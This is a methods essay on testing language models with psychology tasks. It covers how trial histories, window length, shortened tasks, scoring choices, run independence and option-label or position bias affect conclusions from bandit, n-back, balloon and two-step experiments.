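Showing the model only its most recent trials suits some tasks better than others. In the restless bandit, payouts from several blocks ago are of very little use for judging which machine is better now, so leaving them out does little harm. In instrumental learning, each machine's odds stay the same throughout, so old payouts remain useful. Near the end of that task, a 40-line window would hold only about ten lines for each of the four pairs, although the model had played each pair more than twenty times. The model could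 then respond only to recent payouts, and the fitted learning rate might rise for that reason alone.

A third option is to replace the list with a summary. *EVOLvE* (2024), a study of how models explore, includes templates for both. The list gives the reward from every round, while the summary gives the number of times the model chose each option and that option's average reward. For a two-armed bandit, the summary could replace 400 lines with two short entries.

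Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared raw and summarised histories in their five-button task. The only combination of model and prompt that explored successfully was GPT-4 with a summarised history, a hint about exploring and a reminder to reason step by step. They then ran this version and an otherwise identical one with the raw history 40 times each, for 200 rounds per run. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of the runs with the summary and 12% of those with the raw history. That is about one run against five, so the comparison on its own is weak evidence. The typical run earned slightly more with the raw history, because most of the runs that did not fail settled on the best button sooner.

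The summary had a different effect without the hint and the reasoning. GPT-4 picked the button with the best average so far in 52% of rounds with the raw list and 99% with the summary. It failed to return to the best button in 5 of 10 runs with the list and 6 of 10 with the summary. The averages seem to have turned the task into picking the largest number on a short list. A researcher measuring exploration would get quite different results from the two formats, even though the buttons and payouts are the same.

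A summary can also mislead the player when the payouts change over time. Say that machine J has averaged 60 dollars over 15 plays and machine F 40 dollars over 5, and then they swap. After five more plays of J at 40 dollars each, J's overall average is

(15 × 60 + 5 × 40) / 20 = 55

In the summary, J is still ahead by 15 dollars, while a list would show five poor payouts in a row. J's average will stay above 40 however long the player keeps choosing it. A separate summary for each block would solve this, but it would also reveal when the machines had switched, which the player is supposed to find out.

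The more a summary helps, the more of the task it does for the model. One of the *EVOLvE* templates adds two numbers for each option, an "exploration bonus" and an "exploitation bonus", which a standard algorithm has calculated in advance. These are useful for building a system that decides well, but in a psychological test they give away part of the answer. Even plain averages spare the model from keeping track of results, which is much of what people have to do in learning tasks. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also note that summarising saves little when there are many options or situations, because each average then covers only a few rounds.

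### One conversation or many

Some experiments don't need a history. Duan, Li and Cai (2024) distinguish two designs in *MacBehaviour*, a software package for running experiments on language models. In the multiple-trials-per-run design, the model receives the trials one after another in the same conversation, with all earlier prompts and answers as context. In the one-trial-per-run design, every trial starts a new conversation. The package can check in advance whether a long conversation will fit. It estimates the tokens at the last trial, when the history is longest, counting every earlier answer at its full allowance. With 32 trials and an allowance of 80 tokens per answer, the answers alone could take 2,560 tokens.

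Duan and colleagues ran the same experiment both ways. English speakers tend to treat an invented name that ends in a vowel sound, such as Corla, as a woman's name, and one that ends in a consonant, such as Corlak, as a man's. The models completed sentences about such names, and the researchers counted how often they used "she" or "her":

| Model | One conversation: vowel / consonant | Difference | Separate conversations: vowel / consonant | Difference |
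|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% / 34% | 30 points | 68% / 8% | 60 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 38% / 11% | 27 points | 63% / 12% | 51 points |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 42% / 21% | 21 points | 36% / 7% | 29 points |

All three models showed the effect in both designs, but it was larger in separate conversations. Perhaps the pronouns a model had already written influenced later ones and diluted the effect of each new name. But the instructions also differed. In the long conversation, the model received them once, at the start, including a statement that the sentences were unrelated. In the separate conversations, it received a shorter version with every sentence. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation history.

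De Langis and colleagues prefer separate dialogues in many cases, because these rule out order effects, but they prefer a single dialogue when earlier trials are supposed to influence later ones. The card-sorting task belongs in a single dialogue, since a player with no record of feedback can't work out the rule. Bandit tasks do too, because the model has to learn from earlier trials. Splitting 400 trials of the restless bandit into five dialogues of 80 would leave 15 switches instead of 19, and the model would start each dialogue with no experience of either machine. The choice is less obvious for questionnaires, because people normally see the items together.

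Testing a model in separate conversations also creates a mismatch with the human experiment if each person did many trials in a row. Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *HLB*, a comparison of how people and models use language, by giving each person a single trial from each of ten language experiments, in random order. The models answered every item in a new conversation, so neither group had practised on earlier trials of the same experiment. This design required 1,905 valid participants because each person contributed so little data.

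### Can a small window imitate human memory?

A complete history gives the model a perfect record, so researchers may be tempted to shorten it to imitate human forgetting.

The goal-selection study tried this in a game about brewing potions. On each trial, the player picks one of six potions and then guesses which two or four ingredients it needs, and in which order. There are 12 practice trials, 144 trials with a free choice of potion, and a surprise test of 32 trials without feedback. Many people tried the ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen: first and second, first and third, and so on. That way, the player needs to remember only the last combination, not every failed one. People did this 13.4 times on average, while the models' averages ranged from 0.5 to 3.6.

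The models may not have needed the strategy of trying ingredients in order, since every failed recipe was in their prompts. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with only the last 12, 24, 48 or 120 trials in the prompt. As the window shrank, most models became less accurate in the free-choice phase, the test or both. But their choice of potions hardly changed, and if anything they tried the ingredients in order less often. The researchers call trimming the window a "crude approximation" of human memory.

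This result suggests that the models differ from people in more than having a perfect record of past trials, but it is limited evidence about memory. Even with the full history, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose the same potion as on the previous trial more than 90% of the time. A model that keeps choosing one potion rarely needs information from 50 trials ago, so trimming the history would not affect it much. Trimming may also directly cause part of the lower test accuracy. If the window moves along during the test, a 12-trial window contains no feedback from the thirteenth test trial on.

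A window also forgets in a different way from people. In the standard learning-rate formula, the weight of a payout from k plays earlier is

weight = α × (1 − α)^k

With α at 0.3, the latest payout has a weight of 0.30, one from five plays earlier 0.05, and one from ten plays earlier less than 0.01. A 12-line window, by contrast, keeps the latest 12 lines equally easy to read and drops everything older. It drops old recipes whether they worked or failed, although a person would be far more likely to remember one that worked.

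In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tried other ways of making models forget. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With ordinary instructions, all the models performed almost perfectly. The models repeated sequences of up to 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88. Telling the models to act like human participants, or reminding them that human memory is limited, made little difference on most tasks.

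What worked better was a restricted notebook. The model first reads the material and writes up to four labelled notes, a number based on estimates of human working memory. It then answers from the notes alone. To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues compared the spread of scores among people and models:

human-likeness = 1 − distance between the two distributions

For example, if every person remembered 7 digits and every model 20, on a scale from 0 to 20, the distance would be 13/20 and the human-likeness 0.35. The notebook raised the digit-span score of Qwen3-8B by 0.61, but it made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6 on factual questions about a passage. It limits only the number of notes, so a capable model can put a lot of information into each one. Wang and colleagues also found that models whose scores became more human-like did not always forget in a human-like pattern.

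### Memory or misunderstanding in the n-back task

Even when a model scores like a person on a memory test, it may do so for a different reason. In the n-back task, the participant receives letters one at a time and reports whether each matches the one n steps earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters K, A, K, the third letter is a match. People get much worse as n increases, because they have to keep updating a list of recent letters in their heads.

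In an n-back task, participants see a series of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2023) found that ChatGPT, like people, did worse as n increased, even though all the letters were still in the conversation. The paper described ChatGPT's capacity limit as "strikingly similar" to that of humans.

In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) argued that the models may have misunderstood the task. They used the same sequences of 24 letters but had the models name both letters being compared, as in "a and k are different", so that each answer showed which letter the model had looked up. All eight models were perfect at 1-back. At 2-back, the four weakest models named the right letter at most 15% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and 99% for Llama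 3.1 70B.

The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, kept comparing each letter with the one just before it, as if it were still doing 1-back. We would conclude that a person who did this had misunderstood the instructions. Gemma 2 27B, a middling model, started correctly but drifted into 1-back about halfway through the sequence. The drift became stronger when Hu and Lewis put more 1-back answers into its history. The trial history contributed to the errors because the model copied its earlier mistakes.

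Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all the errors. Llama 3.1 70B clearly understood it, but its accuracy in looking up letters fell to 57% at 10-back. Its yes-or-no answers were right 72% of the time, only slightly better than the 67% a player would score by always saying "different", since 8 of the 24 letters in each sequence are matches. After worked examples that built up from 1-back to 10-back, the model found the right letter 72% of the time and gave the right answer 85% of the time, but its performance still declined as n grew.

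Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, returned to the question with 15 models of up to 14 billion parameters. This time the history always contained the correct earlier answers, so the models could not copy their own mistakes. Gong measured performance with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(share of matches reported) − z(share of false alarms)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A player who reports 84% of the matches and gives false alarms on 16% of the other letters has a d′ of about 2, and a player who guesses has a d′ of 0. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Gong also checked whether each model's answers fitted a different value of n better than the correct one. They did in only 14 of 90 cases, all small models at 4-back or above, so models doing an easier version of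 the task can't explain most of the decline.

The errors were concentrated on lures, letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. At 2-back, the models typically mistook 79% of the lures one step away from the target position for matches, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. People make this kind of error too. Gong then examined the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier position contributes to the next output. When a model missed a real match, the parts most important for the task had usually attended to the right letter. A simple classifier could also distinguish matches from lures using the model's internal activity, even in most cases where the model answered incorrectly.

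Gong tested what caused the errors with two interventions. Focusing attention more sharply raised d′ by a median of at most 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. The correct letter was available and the model had generally found it, but the other letters interfered with the answer. This explanation resembles theories that attribute limits on human working memory to interference. The results don't suggest that a memory store was full or, for most of these models, that the model misunderstood the task.

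The models in these experiments were small or are now old. All nine models that Wang and colleagues tested were close to perfect at 1-back to 3-back, so getting human-like scores from them would require a harder task. Trimming the history to the last two letters would make a 2-back task easier, because the target would always be the oldest letter in the prompt and most of the competing letters would be gone. Removing one more letter would make the task impossible.

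## What fewer trials do to the scores

A score based on a few trials depends more on luck than one based on many. Psychologists express this as reliability, the degree to which a test gives the same score when someone repeats it. At a reliability of 1, all the differences between players' scores are real, and at 0 they are all noise. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

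r_new = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is the new length divided by the old one. Cutting the restless bandit from 20 blocks to 4 makes k equal to 0.2. If the full version had a reliability of 0.80 (an assumed value), the short one would have

(0.2 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.80) = 0.16 / 0.36 ≈ 0.44

The formula follows from how noise averages out. Suppose real differences between players have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1 in the full test. Real differences then make up 4/5 of the total variance, or 0.80. With a fifth of the trials, the noise variance is five times as large, and the share falls to 4/9, or 0.44.

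This calculation assumes that all trials measure the same thing equally well and that the errors on different trials are unrelated. A vocabulary test with interchangeable words comes close to meeting these assumptions. A learning task breaks the first one, because the first trials show how someone guesses before knowing anything and the last ones show what they have learned. *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use* reports correlations for people playing the balloon task, in which each pump earns money and a burst loses it. Scores from the first ten balloons correlate with the total at about 0.6, and scores from balloons 11 to 20 and 21 to 30 at about 0.8. If balloons were interchangeable, all three figures would be about the same. The first ten are the least informative, so the formula probably understates the loss when a researcher keeps only those.

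Reliability also depends on how much the test-takers differ. If the real variance among a group of models were 16 instead of 4, the short test in the example would have a reliability of 16/21, or 0.76, even though each score would be just as noisy. A shortened test can therefore rank very different models consistently and still be too imprecise to place any one of them relative to people.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that most of the models it tested kept a similar attitude to risk within a task and across tasks. But a model can also be consistent because it ignores the odds. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), players saw the odds before each bet. People bet more when the odds improved, while two of the models bet around 90% at every level of risk. A test of such a model would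 be highly reliable at almost any length.

### Fewer balloons, fewer bursts

In CogBench, Coda-Forno and colleagues used ten balloons of each of three types in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, and they give 15 per type as the human number. In the original 2002 study, which they cite for the task, each person played 90 balloons, 30 of each colour, according to *Burst Beliefs* (De Groot, 2020), a review of the task's problems. The figure of 15 may come from another human dataset, but CogBench kept a third of the original study's balloons, not the two thirds that 15 per type would imply.

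The original was also structured differently. According to PsyToolkit, a library of ready-made psychology experiments, it began with 30 balloons in mixed colours, ten of each, and then presented 20 of each colour in a row. The models' version is only as long as the first block, so the models never got a long series of one type of balloon to learn from.

To decide when a balloon bursts, the program draws numbers from 1 to N without putting them back, one for each pump, and the balloon bursts when it draws a 1. N is 8, 32 or 128, depending on the type. This makes every burst point from 1 to N equally likely. If a player plans k pumps, the balloon survives with probability (N − k)/N, and the average earnings are

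k × (N − k) / N

Average earnings are highest at k = N/2. For the 128-pump balloon, the best plan is 64 pumps, which earns 32 points on average. The table gives the earnings for four plans on this balloon and the probability of seeing no burst in 10, 15 or 30 balloons. For example, a player who always makes 10 pumps has a 118/128 chance of avoiding a burst on each balloon, so the probability of seeing no burst in 10 balloons is (118/128)¹⁰, or about 0.44.

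| Planned pumps | Average points | No burst in 10 | No burst in 15 | No burst in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 23.0 | 0.07 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 64 | 32.0 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Nobody tells the players how likely a burst is, so they must learn it from the balloons. A shorter task gives them less evidence, and cautious players lose the most. Someone who stops at 10 pumps and never sees a burst knows only that the burst points were all above 10, which would be unsurprising whether N was 128 or 1,000. Over 30 balloons with N = 128, the same player would see two or three bursts on average and could roughly estimate the risk.

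People seem to learn during the task. De Groot reports that they come closer to 64 pumps in the last ten balloons than in earlier ones, though they usually score only 26 to 35. A ten-balloon version ends before this improvement can appear.

Chance also affects scores more in a short task. The 2002 study balanced the burst points so that they averaged 64 in every set of ten 128-pump balloons, and it gave every participant the same ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe sampling from the same distributions but mention no such balancing. With ten independent draws, the average burst point has a standard deviation of about 12, so it could easily be 52 in one run and 76 in another. *Heat stress impacts affective processes and risk-taking behaviour*, a human study with only 20 balloons, fixed the first three burst points at 37, 27 and 32 pumps to guard against early luck. Researchers who shorten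 the task for models could do the same.

### Scoring players who always inflate

The standard human score is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. If a player never stops pumping, every balloon bursts and there is nothing to average. Some models did this, so Coda-Forno and colleagues used the average number of inflation attempts on all balloons instead.

Neither score measures exactly how many pumps a player was willing to make. When a balloon bursts, the researcher knows that the player wanted at least that many pumps, but not how many more. Statisticians call this censoring. Leaving out burst balloons doesn't solve the problem, because the balloons on which a player takes the most risk are the most likely to burst. Suppose a player plans 20 pumps on half of the 128-pump balloons and 60 on the rest, an average of 40. The standard score would be about 35 and the average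 number of attempts about 32.

Changing the score affects the comparison with people. Someone who always plans 30 pumps gets 30 on the standard score but 26.6 on the new one. A model that played exactly like this person would seem 11% more cautious if a researcher compared its result on the new score with a published human average on the standard score. Rescoring the human data balloon by balloon, using the new score, avoids the problem.

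But it doesn't carry over the evidence that the score reflects risk-taking outside the laboratory. De Groot notes that the 2002 study linked gambling, drug use and other risky behaviour only to scores on the 128-pump balloon, because the ranges of the other two balloons were too narrow to separate people well. A model that always chooses to inflate will average 64.5 attempts on that balloon but only 4.5 on the 8-pump one, so an average over all three types mixes very different scales.

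In CogBench, the models either never took a risk or always risked everything. The earnings formula, k × (N − k)/N, gives zero for both strategies (k = 0 and k = N), so the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and its chat version performed equally badly even though their strategies were opposite.

The prompt may have helped to produce these extremes. In the example that Coda-Forno and colleagues print, the model chooses between "skip" and "inflate" before each pump, but the question doesn't include the number of pumps so far on the current balloon. If the real prompts also left this out, the model would see the same text before every pump on a balloon. At a temperature of 0 it would then give the same answer each time, so it would either skip at once or inflate until the balloon burst. The example may not be a faithful record, since its history includes balloons on which the player stopped after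 four or five pumps. Still, researchers should check whether the real prompts included the pump count before concluding that a model has an extreme attitude to risk, and adding balloons wouldn't make up for a missing count.

Another way to avoid censoring is to have players name a number of pumps in advance. In two human studies that did this and also revealed every burst point, people averaged 58.5 and 61.9 pumps, about twice the usual score. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduced the task to a single question about the number of pumps and read four open models' answers from their token probabilities. This saves context and needs no repeated sampling, but the models never see a burst and so can't learn from one, which makes their answers closer to a stated plan than to play in the original game.

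Naming a number also makes the task easier to solve by calculation. De Groot describes a subgroup of participants, often with a scientific or technical background, who work out the best plan and keep answering 64. Their answers reflect mathematical ability more than willingness to take risks. The same could be true of a language model that knows the formula.

### Twenty rounds of the two-step task

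*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task with 17 people, who each played 201 rounds after 50 rounds of practice. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 200 runs of 20 rounds, and CogBench uses 100 runs of the same length by default. In the task's usual story, a spaceship lands on the wrong planet 30% of the time, so there are about 6 wrong landings in a run of 20 rounds and about 60 in a human session.

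The measure of planning depends on these wrong landings. The table shows how often two invented players repeat their choice of spaceship. One repeats whatever led to treasure (psychologists call this model-free), while the other considers where each ship usually goes (model-based).

| Previous round | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure after a normal landing | 70% | 70% |
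| Junk after a normal landing | 40% | 40% |
| Treasure after a wrong landing | 70% | 40% |
| Junk after a wrong landing | 40% | 70% |

The interaction is the effect of treasure after normal landings minus its effect after wrong ones. For the model-free player it is (70 − 40) − (70 − 40) = 0 percentage points, and for the model-based player it is (70 − 40) − (40 − 70) = 60 percentage points. Coda-Forno and colleagues use the regression coefficient for this interaction as their score for model-basedness. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the model-based strategy had a median weight of 39%.

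A single run of 20 rounds gives very little information about the interaction. It contains about three wrong landings with treasure and three with junk, so the percentage for each kind will usually be 0, 33, 67 or 100. Pooling 100 runs gives almost 300 rounds of each kind, which is enough for a precise average.

However, pooling doesn't correct an error that occurs in every run. In the human version, each alien's chance of treasure drifts by a random amount each round, with a standard deviation of 0.025, and stays between 0.25 and 0.75. The typical total change grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so it is 0.025 × √20 ≈ 0.11 after 20 rounds and would be 0.35 after 200 if there were no limits. If the text version has the same drift, a planet that starts better will usually stay better for the whole run.

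In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated model-free players and found that these players also produce the interaction if one planet pays more than the other throughout, or if the payouts drift too slowly for the number of rounds.

For example, suppose one planet gives treasure 80% of the time and the other 20%, as in one of their simulations, and a player has learned to prefer the ship that usually goes to the rich planet. It repeats that choice 90% of the time and the other choice 50%, whatever happened in the last round. In the long run, it picks the better ship on five rounds out of six. Treasure after a normal landing usually means it had picked the better ship, and so does junk after a wrong landing. It therefore repeats its choice 88% of the time in those two cases and 72% in the other two. The interaction is 32 points, even though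 the player ignores where it landed.

Adding runs would only make this false result look more certain. Feher da Silva and Hare remove the false interaction by adding two variables to the regression: which ship the player chose and where it landed. A preference unrelated to the payouts, such as one for the name "X", does cancel out across runs if each planet is the rich one equally often.

How much this affected GPT-3's result depends on the chances of treasure in its runs. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* used starting chances of 0.25 and 0.75 for the aliens on one planet and 0.4 and 0.6 on the other. A player who always trades with the better alien would get treasure 70.5% of the time with one ship and 64.5% with the other. This gap is much smaller than the 62% against 38% in the example above, so any false interaction should be smaller too. Simulating a model-free player in the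 same 20-round games would give an estimate of its size.

### More runs or longer runs

Ten runs of 20 trials contain as many trials as one run of 200, but they answer a different question. Take an invented player whose chance of choosing correctly on trial t is

0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−t/50))

The player starts at 50% and slowly approaches 90%. The average is about 57% over the first 20 trials and 80% over 200. Adding more runs of 20 trials brings the estimate closer to 57%, not 80%, because the player starts each run having learned nothing.

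In the two-step task, a model never reaches the point where the human data begin, because people first had 50 practice rounds. The experimenters also told them that each first choice led mainly to one of the two second stages, but not which one. The cover story partly makes up for this. Daw and colleagues labelled the first choices with Tibetan characters, so people had to learn where each one led. In the text version, a model chooses the spaceship "to planet X", and that name reveals the usual destination.

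Longer runs matter less if a player doesn't change with experience. A researcher can test this by doing a few long runs and plotting the score in successive blocks of trials. If the curve is flat after 20 trials, many short runs are enough. If it is still rising, short runs measure only the beginning of learning, and the researcher should compare them with human data from the same early trials.

### Learning rates from short sequences

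Some behavioural metrics are parameters of a fitted formula, and these need more data than simple averages. For the learning rate α in CogBench's instrumental learning task, a model supplies only 24 choices per pair of machines. Coda-Forno and colleagues combine the formula that updates each machine's estimated value V with one that turns the values into choices:

P(machine A) = σ(β × (V_A − V_B))

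The number β determines how strongly the choice depends on the difference in value. Different combinations of α and β can produce similar choices. Suppose both values start at 0 and machine A pays 1 dollar the first time. One player has α = 0.3 and β = 5, and another has α = 0.5 and β = 3. In both cases β × V_A is 1.5, so both players choose A again with probability 0.82. After a second win the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.90. Telling these players apart takes many choices, and 24 per pair may not be enough.

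The measure of optimism bias splits the data further. It uses one learning rate for payouts better than expected and another for payouts worse than expected, and subtracts the second from the first. Almost all of the seven well-known models that Coda-Forno and colleagues examined closely had a very strong optimism bias. But a model that tends to repeat its last choice, whatever the payout, would probably get a similar score. It stays with a machine after a loss, and the formula can fit that behavior only with a low learning rate for payouts worse than expected.

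A temperature of 0 causes a further problem, because the formula assumes that choices are partly random and the model's answers are not. If a model always picks the machine with the higher estimated value, β can grow without limit. Any α that gives the chosen machine the higher value on every trial then fits equally well. With 24 choices per pair, a wide range of learning rates might do so, and the fitted value would depend on the fitting program's settings.

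Parameter recovery is a way to find out whether the fitted numbers mean anything:

1. Choose known values, such as α = 0.3 and β = 5.
2. Simulate a player with those values on the shortened task, with the same number of trials and the same payouts as the language model gets.
3. Fit the formula to the simulated choices as if α and β were unknown.
4. Repeat this for many values and compare the fitted numbers with the true ones.

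If simulated players with a true α of 0.3 get fitted values anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, a fitted value of 0.6 for a language model is close to meaningless. The simulation should also include players who choose without randomness and players who repeat their own choices, since language models may do either. Feher da Silva and Hare recommend running such tests before collecting any data, while the researcher can still change the number of trials.

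Parameter recovery can fail even on established human tasks. De Groot cites a test of a leading formula for the balloon task. The formula breaks behaviour down into risk-taking, consistency and learning, but the test could not reliably recover the learning parameters. Using fewer balloons would make this worse, so a simple average is safer for a short version.

### Does each run count as a participant?

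Daw and colleagues tested 17 people, let the effects differ from person to person in their analysis, and found a clearly positive interaction in 10 of the 17. Testing several people lets a researcher ask whether an effect would appear in other people too. Running GPT-3 200 times only lets a researcher ask whether the effect would appear in further runs of GPT-3.

At a temperature of 0, even those runs are less independent than they seem. If the option names stay the same, every run of the two-step task starts with the same prompt, so the first choice is also the same. After one round, only four histories are possible, because the landing is either normal or wrong and is followed by either treasure or junk. The 200 choices of spaceship in the second round are therefore responses to at most four different prompts. By the fifth round there can be 256 histories, and the overlap matters much less.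 The two significance tests that Binz and Schulz report for the alien story together cover 3,800 choices, or 19 from each run, and count every choice as a separate observation, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

Shuffling the names and drawing new payouts makes the runs more varied, but the variation still comes from the task. The spread of scores across 100 people also reflects differences in temperament, memory and attention, so it isn't directly comparable with the spread across 100 runs.

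Counting runs as participants also makes almost any difference significant, given enough runs. Suppose two models' scores differ by 1 point and vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20. With 200 runs each, the standard error of the difference is 2, and the difference is not significant. With 20,000 runs each, the standard error is 0.2, and the same 1-point difference is highly significant. The cost of recruiting people limits sample sizes in human studies, but extra runs of a short task are cheap, so the size of a difference matters more than its p-value.

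Reliability is meaningless if all the "participants" are runs of one model with the same instructions. The runs have no real differences between them, so the real variance is 0 and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0 however many trials the test has. To estimate reliability, researchers need to treat different models as the participants and the runs as repeated measurements of each model.

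Different models may not be independent either. Of the 35 models in the CogBench preprint, 24 descend from LLaMA 2. Coda-Forno and colleagues allowed for this with a multilevel regression, which groups related models together, and found that open-source models took fewer risks than proprietary ones. But only six of the models were proprietary, and the risk scores came from the balloon task, where models tended to inflate the balloon either every time or not at all. The result may therefore depend heavily on which extreme a few models happened to go to.

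## Replacing colours, names and option labels

Coda-Forno and colleagues replaced the balloon colours with shuffled letters to keep a label prior out of the results. A label prior is a model's tendency to favour an option because of its name, letter, number or colour. A model may also have a position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list. Researchers deal with both by counterbalancing, which means varying the labels or the order across runs so that no option always benefits.

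### Where label priors come from

A language model learns which tokens are common, so it is more likely to choose a common label. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested this explanation with survey questions. Models tended to pick answer A, perhaps because "A" often begins an English sentence. When the labels included both "A" and "I", which also begins many sentences, small models favoured "I" instead. Not all models favour A, though. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D.

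A model may also learn to favour C from answer keys in its training text, if C is the right answer more often than A. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) considered this explanation in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, but they saw no consistent pattern among models of different sizes trained on the same data, which answer keys alone can't explain. Language models now write exam questions too, and *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that they place the correct answers unevenly. Models trained on such questions could pick up the imbalance.

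Colour words differ in their associations as well as their frequency. English texts often connect red with danger and stopping, and green with safety, so a model might stop inflating a red balloon early without having learned anything about when it bursts. People know these associations too, but may be more or less affected by them than the model is.

The prompt can also bias a model towards or against particular labels. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-30B avoided option C when it answered without examples but favoured it after reading five worked examples. Learning experiments are especially prone to this bias because the trial history repeats the option names many times. After ten lines that begin "You chose J", a model may keep choosing J regardless of the rewards it received.

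### Telling the letter from the place

In *PageRecall* (2026), a system answered 50 multiple-choice questions and chose D 22 times, although the correct answers were spread fairly evenly. D was also the last option, so the counts can't show whether the system favoured the letter or the position. To correct for this, *PageRecall* asked each question three times, with the answer texts in different positions, and took a majority vote. This weakens the combined effect of letter and position but doesn't separate the two, because D is still last every time.

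Zheng and colleagues changed the answer letters to test whether models favour certain letters or certain positions in the list. In one test of GPT-3.5 they shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C. In another they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen answer. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters that the correct answer could have. It was 5.5 percentage points with the normal list, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. If the model had favoured positions, shuffling the letters should have evened out the accuracies. They concluded that the letters were the main cause, although position bias remained considerable in some other models.

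*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes this conclusion, because the effect of shuffling varied widely from model to model. It replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order, but the bias then changed unpredictably. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tried letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N. This somewhat reduced the label prior, but the models showed much more position bias, possibly because they no longer had a strongly preferred letter to choose. A researcher who switches to neutral letters therefore still needs to vary the order of the options.

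With two options, four prompts are enough to separate the effects of letter and position. The better option is labelled F or J and listed first or second, and each prompt uses one of the four combinations. Comparing the prompts that label the better option F with those that label it J gives the effect of the letter, and comparing those that list it first with those that list it second gives the effect of position.

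### How large the effects are

In the 2023 tests, Llama-30B correctly answered 53.1% of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to option A, its score rose to 68.2%, higher than GPT-3.5's score in the same arrangement. When every correct answer was at option D, Llama-30B's score fell to 41.2%.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on newer models. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions. The option letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the figures combine label prior and position bias.

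| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Reasoning reduced the gap for most models, and Li and colleagues found that models with extended reasoning were almost unaffected. But the results in the direct-answer column are closer to what CogBench's one-token format would measure. The gaps also depend on the language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese.

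The newest models can change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked three recent OpenAI models the same questions in different orders, and also asked them twice in the same order. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer in 1.6% of comparisons between different orders and 1.7% of comparisons between identical prompts. GPT-6 Luna did so in 21.0% and 16.8%. Without the repeated prompts, a researcher might have attributed all of Luna's changes to the order. A cautious statistical test detected no preference for particular positions in any of the three models.

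Some recent models have large order effects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), it made no difference which letter stood for which verdict, and being listed first added only 2.1 points overall, but GPT-5 Mini was the exception. It favoured the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view in its own words, but the last by 23.3 points on yes-or-no questions. A correction estimated with one question format could therefore make the bias worse in another.

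Exams probably understate how much option labels affect answers in psychology experiments. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answers to 1,037 law-school admission questions changed GPT-5's score only from 98.8% to 98.7%. Labels have little effect when a model is almost certain of its answer. If a label adds 0.5 to an option's log-odds, a 99% chance of choosing it becomes 99.4%, but a 50% chance becomes 62%. Ok and colleagues found that answers changed mostly on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. Psychologists deliberately create close choices because they reveal the most about a person's preferences.

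*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) replicated psychology studies with a GPT model, then reversed the order of the options in nine studies where the model had given nearly the same answer in every run. In three of the nine, fewer than 90% of the runs still gave the original answer.

### Ways to relabel the options

Researchers use several schemes, often in combination:

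| Scheme | Example | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neutral letters | Slot machines F and J in every run | The meanings of colours and names | A constant preference for F or J |
| Letters drawn at random for each run | Q and D in one run, B and R in the next | A lasting advantage for one letter | Extra noise, and a weaker apparent effect of value |
| Shuffled assignment | A, B and C assigned at random to three types of balloon | A fixed link between a letter and a type | Chance imbalance over a few runs |
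| Swapped order | Each gamble shown both ways round | A consistent advantage for the first or last option | A label prior, if the labels move with the options |
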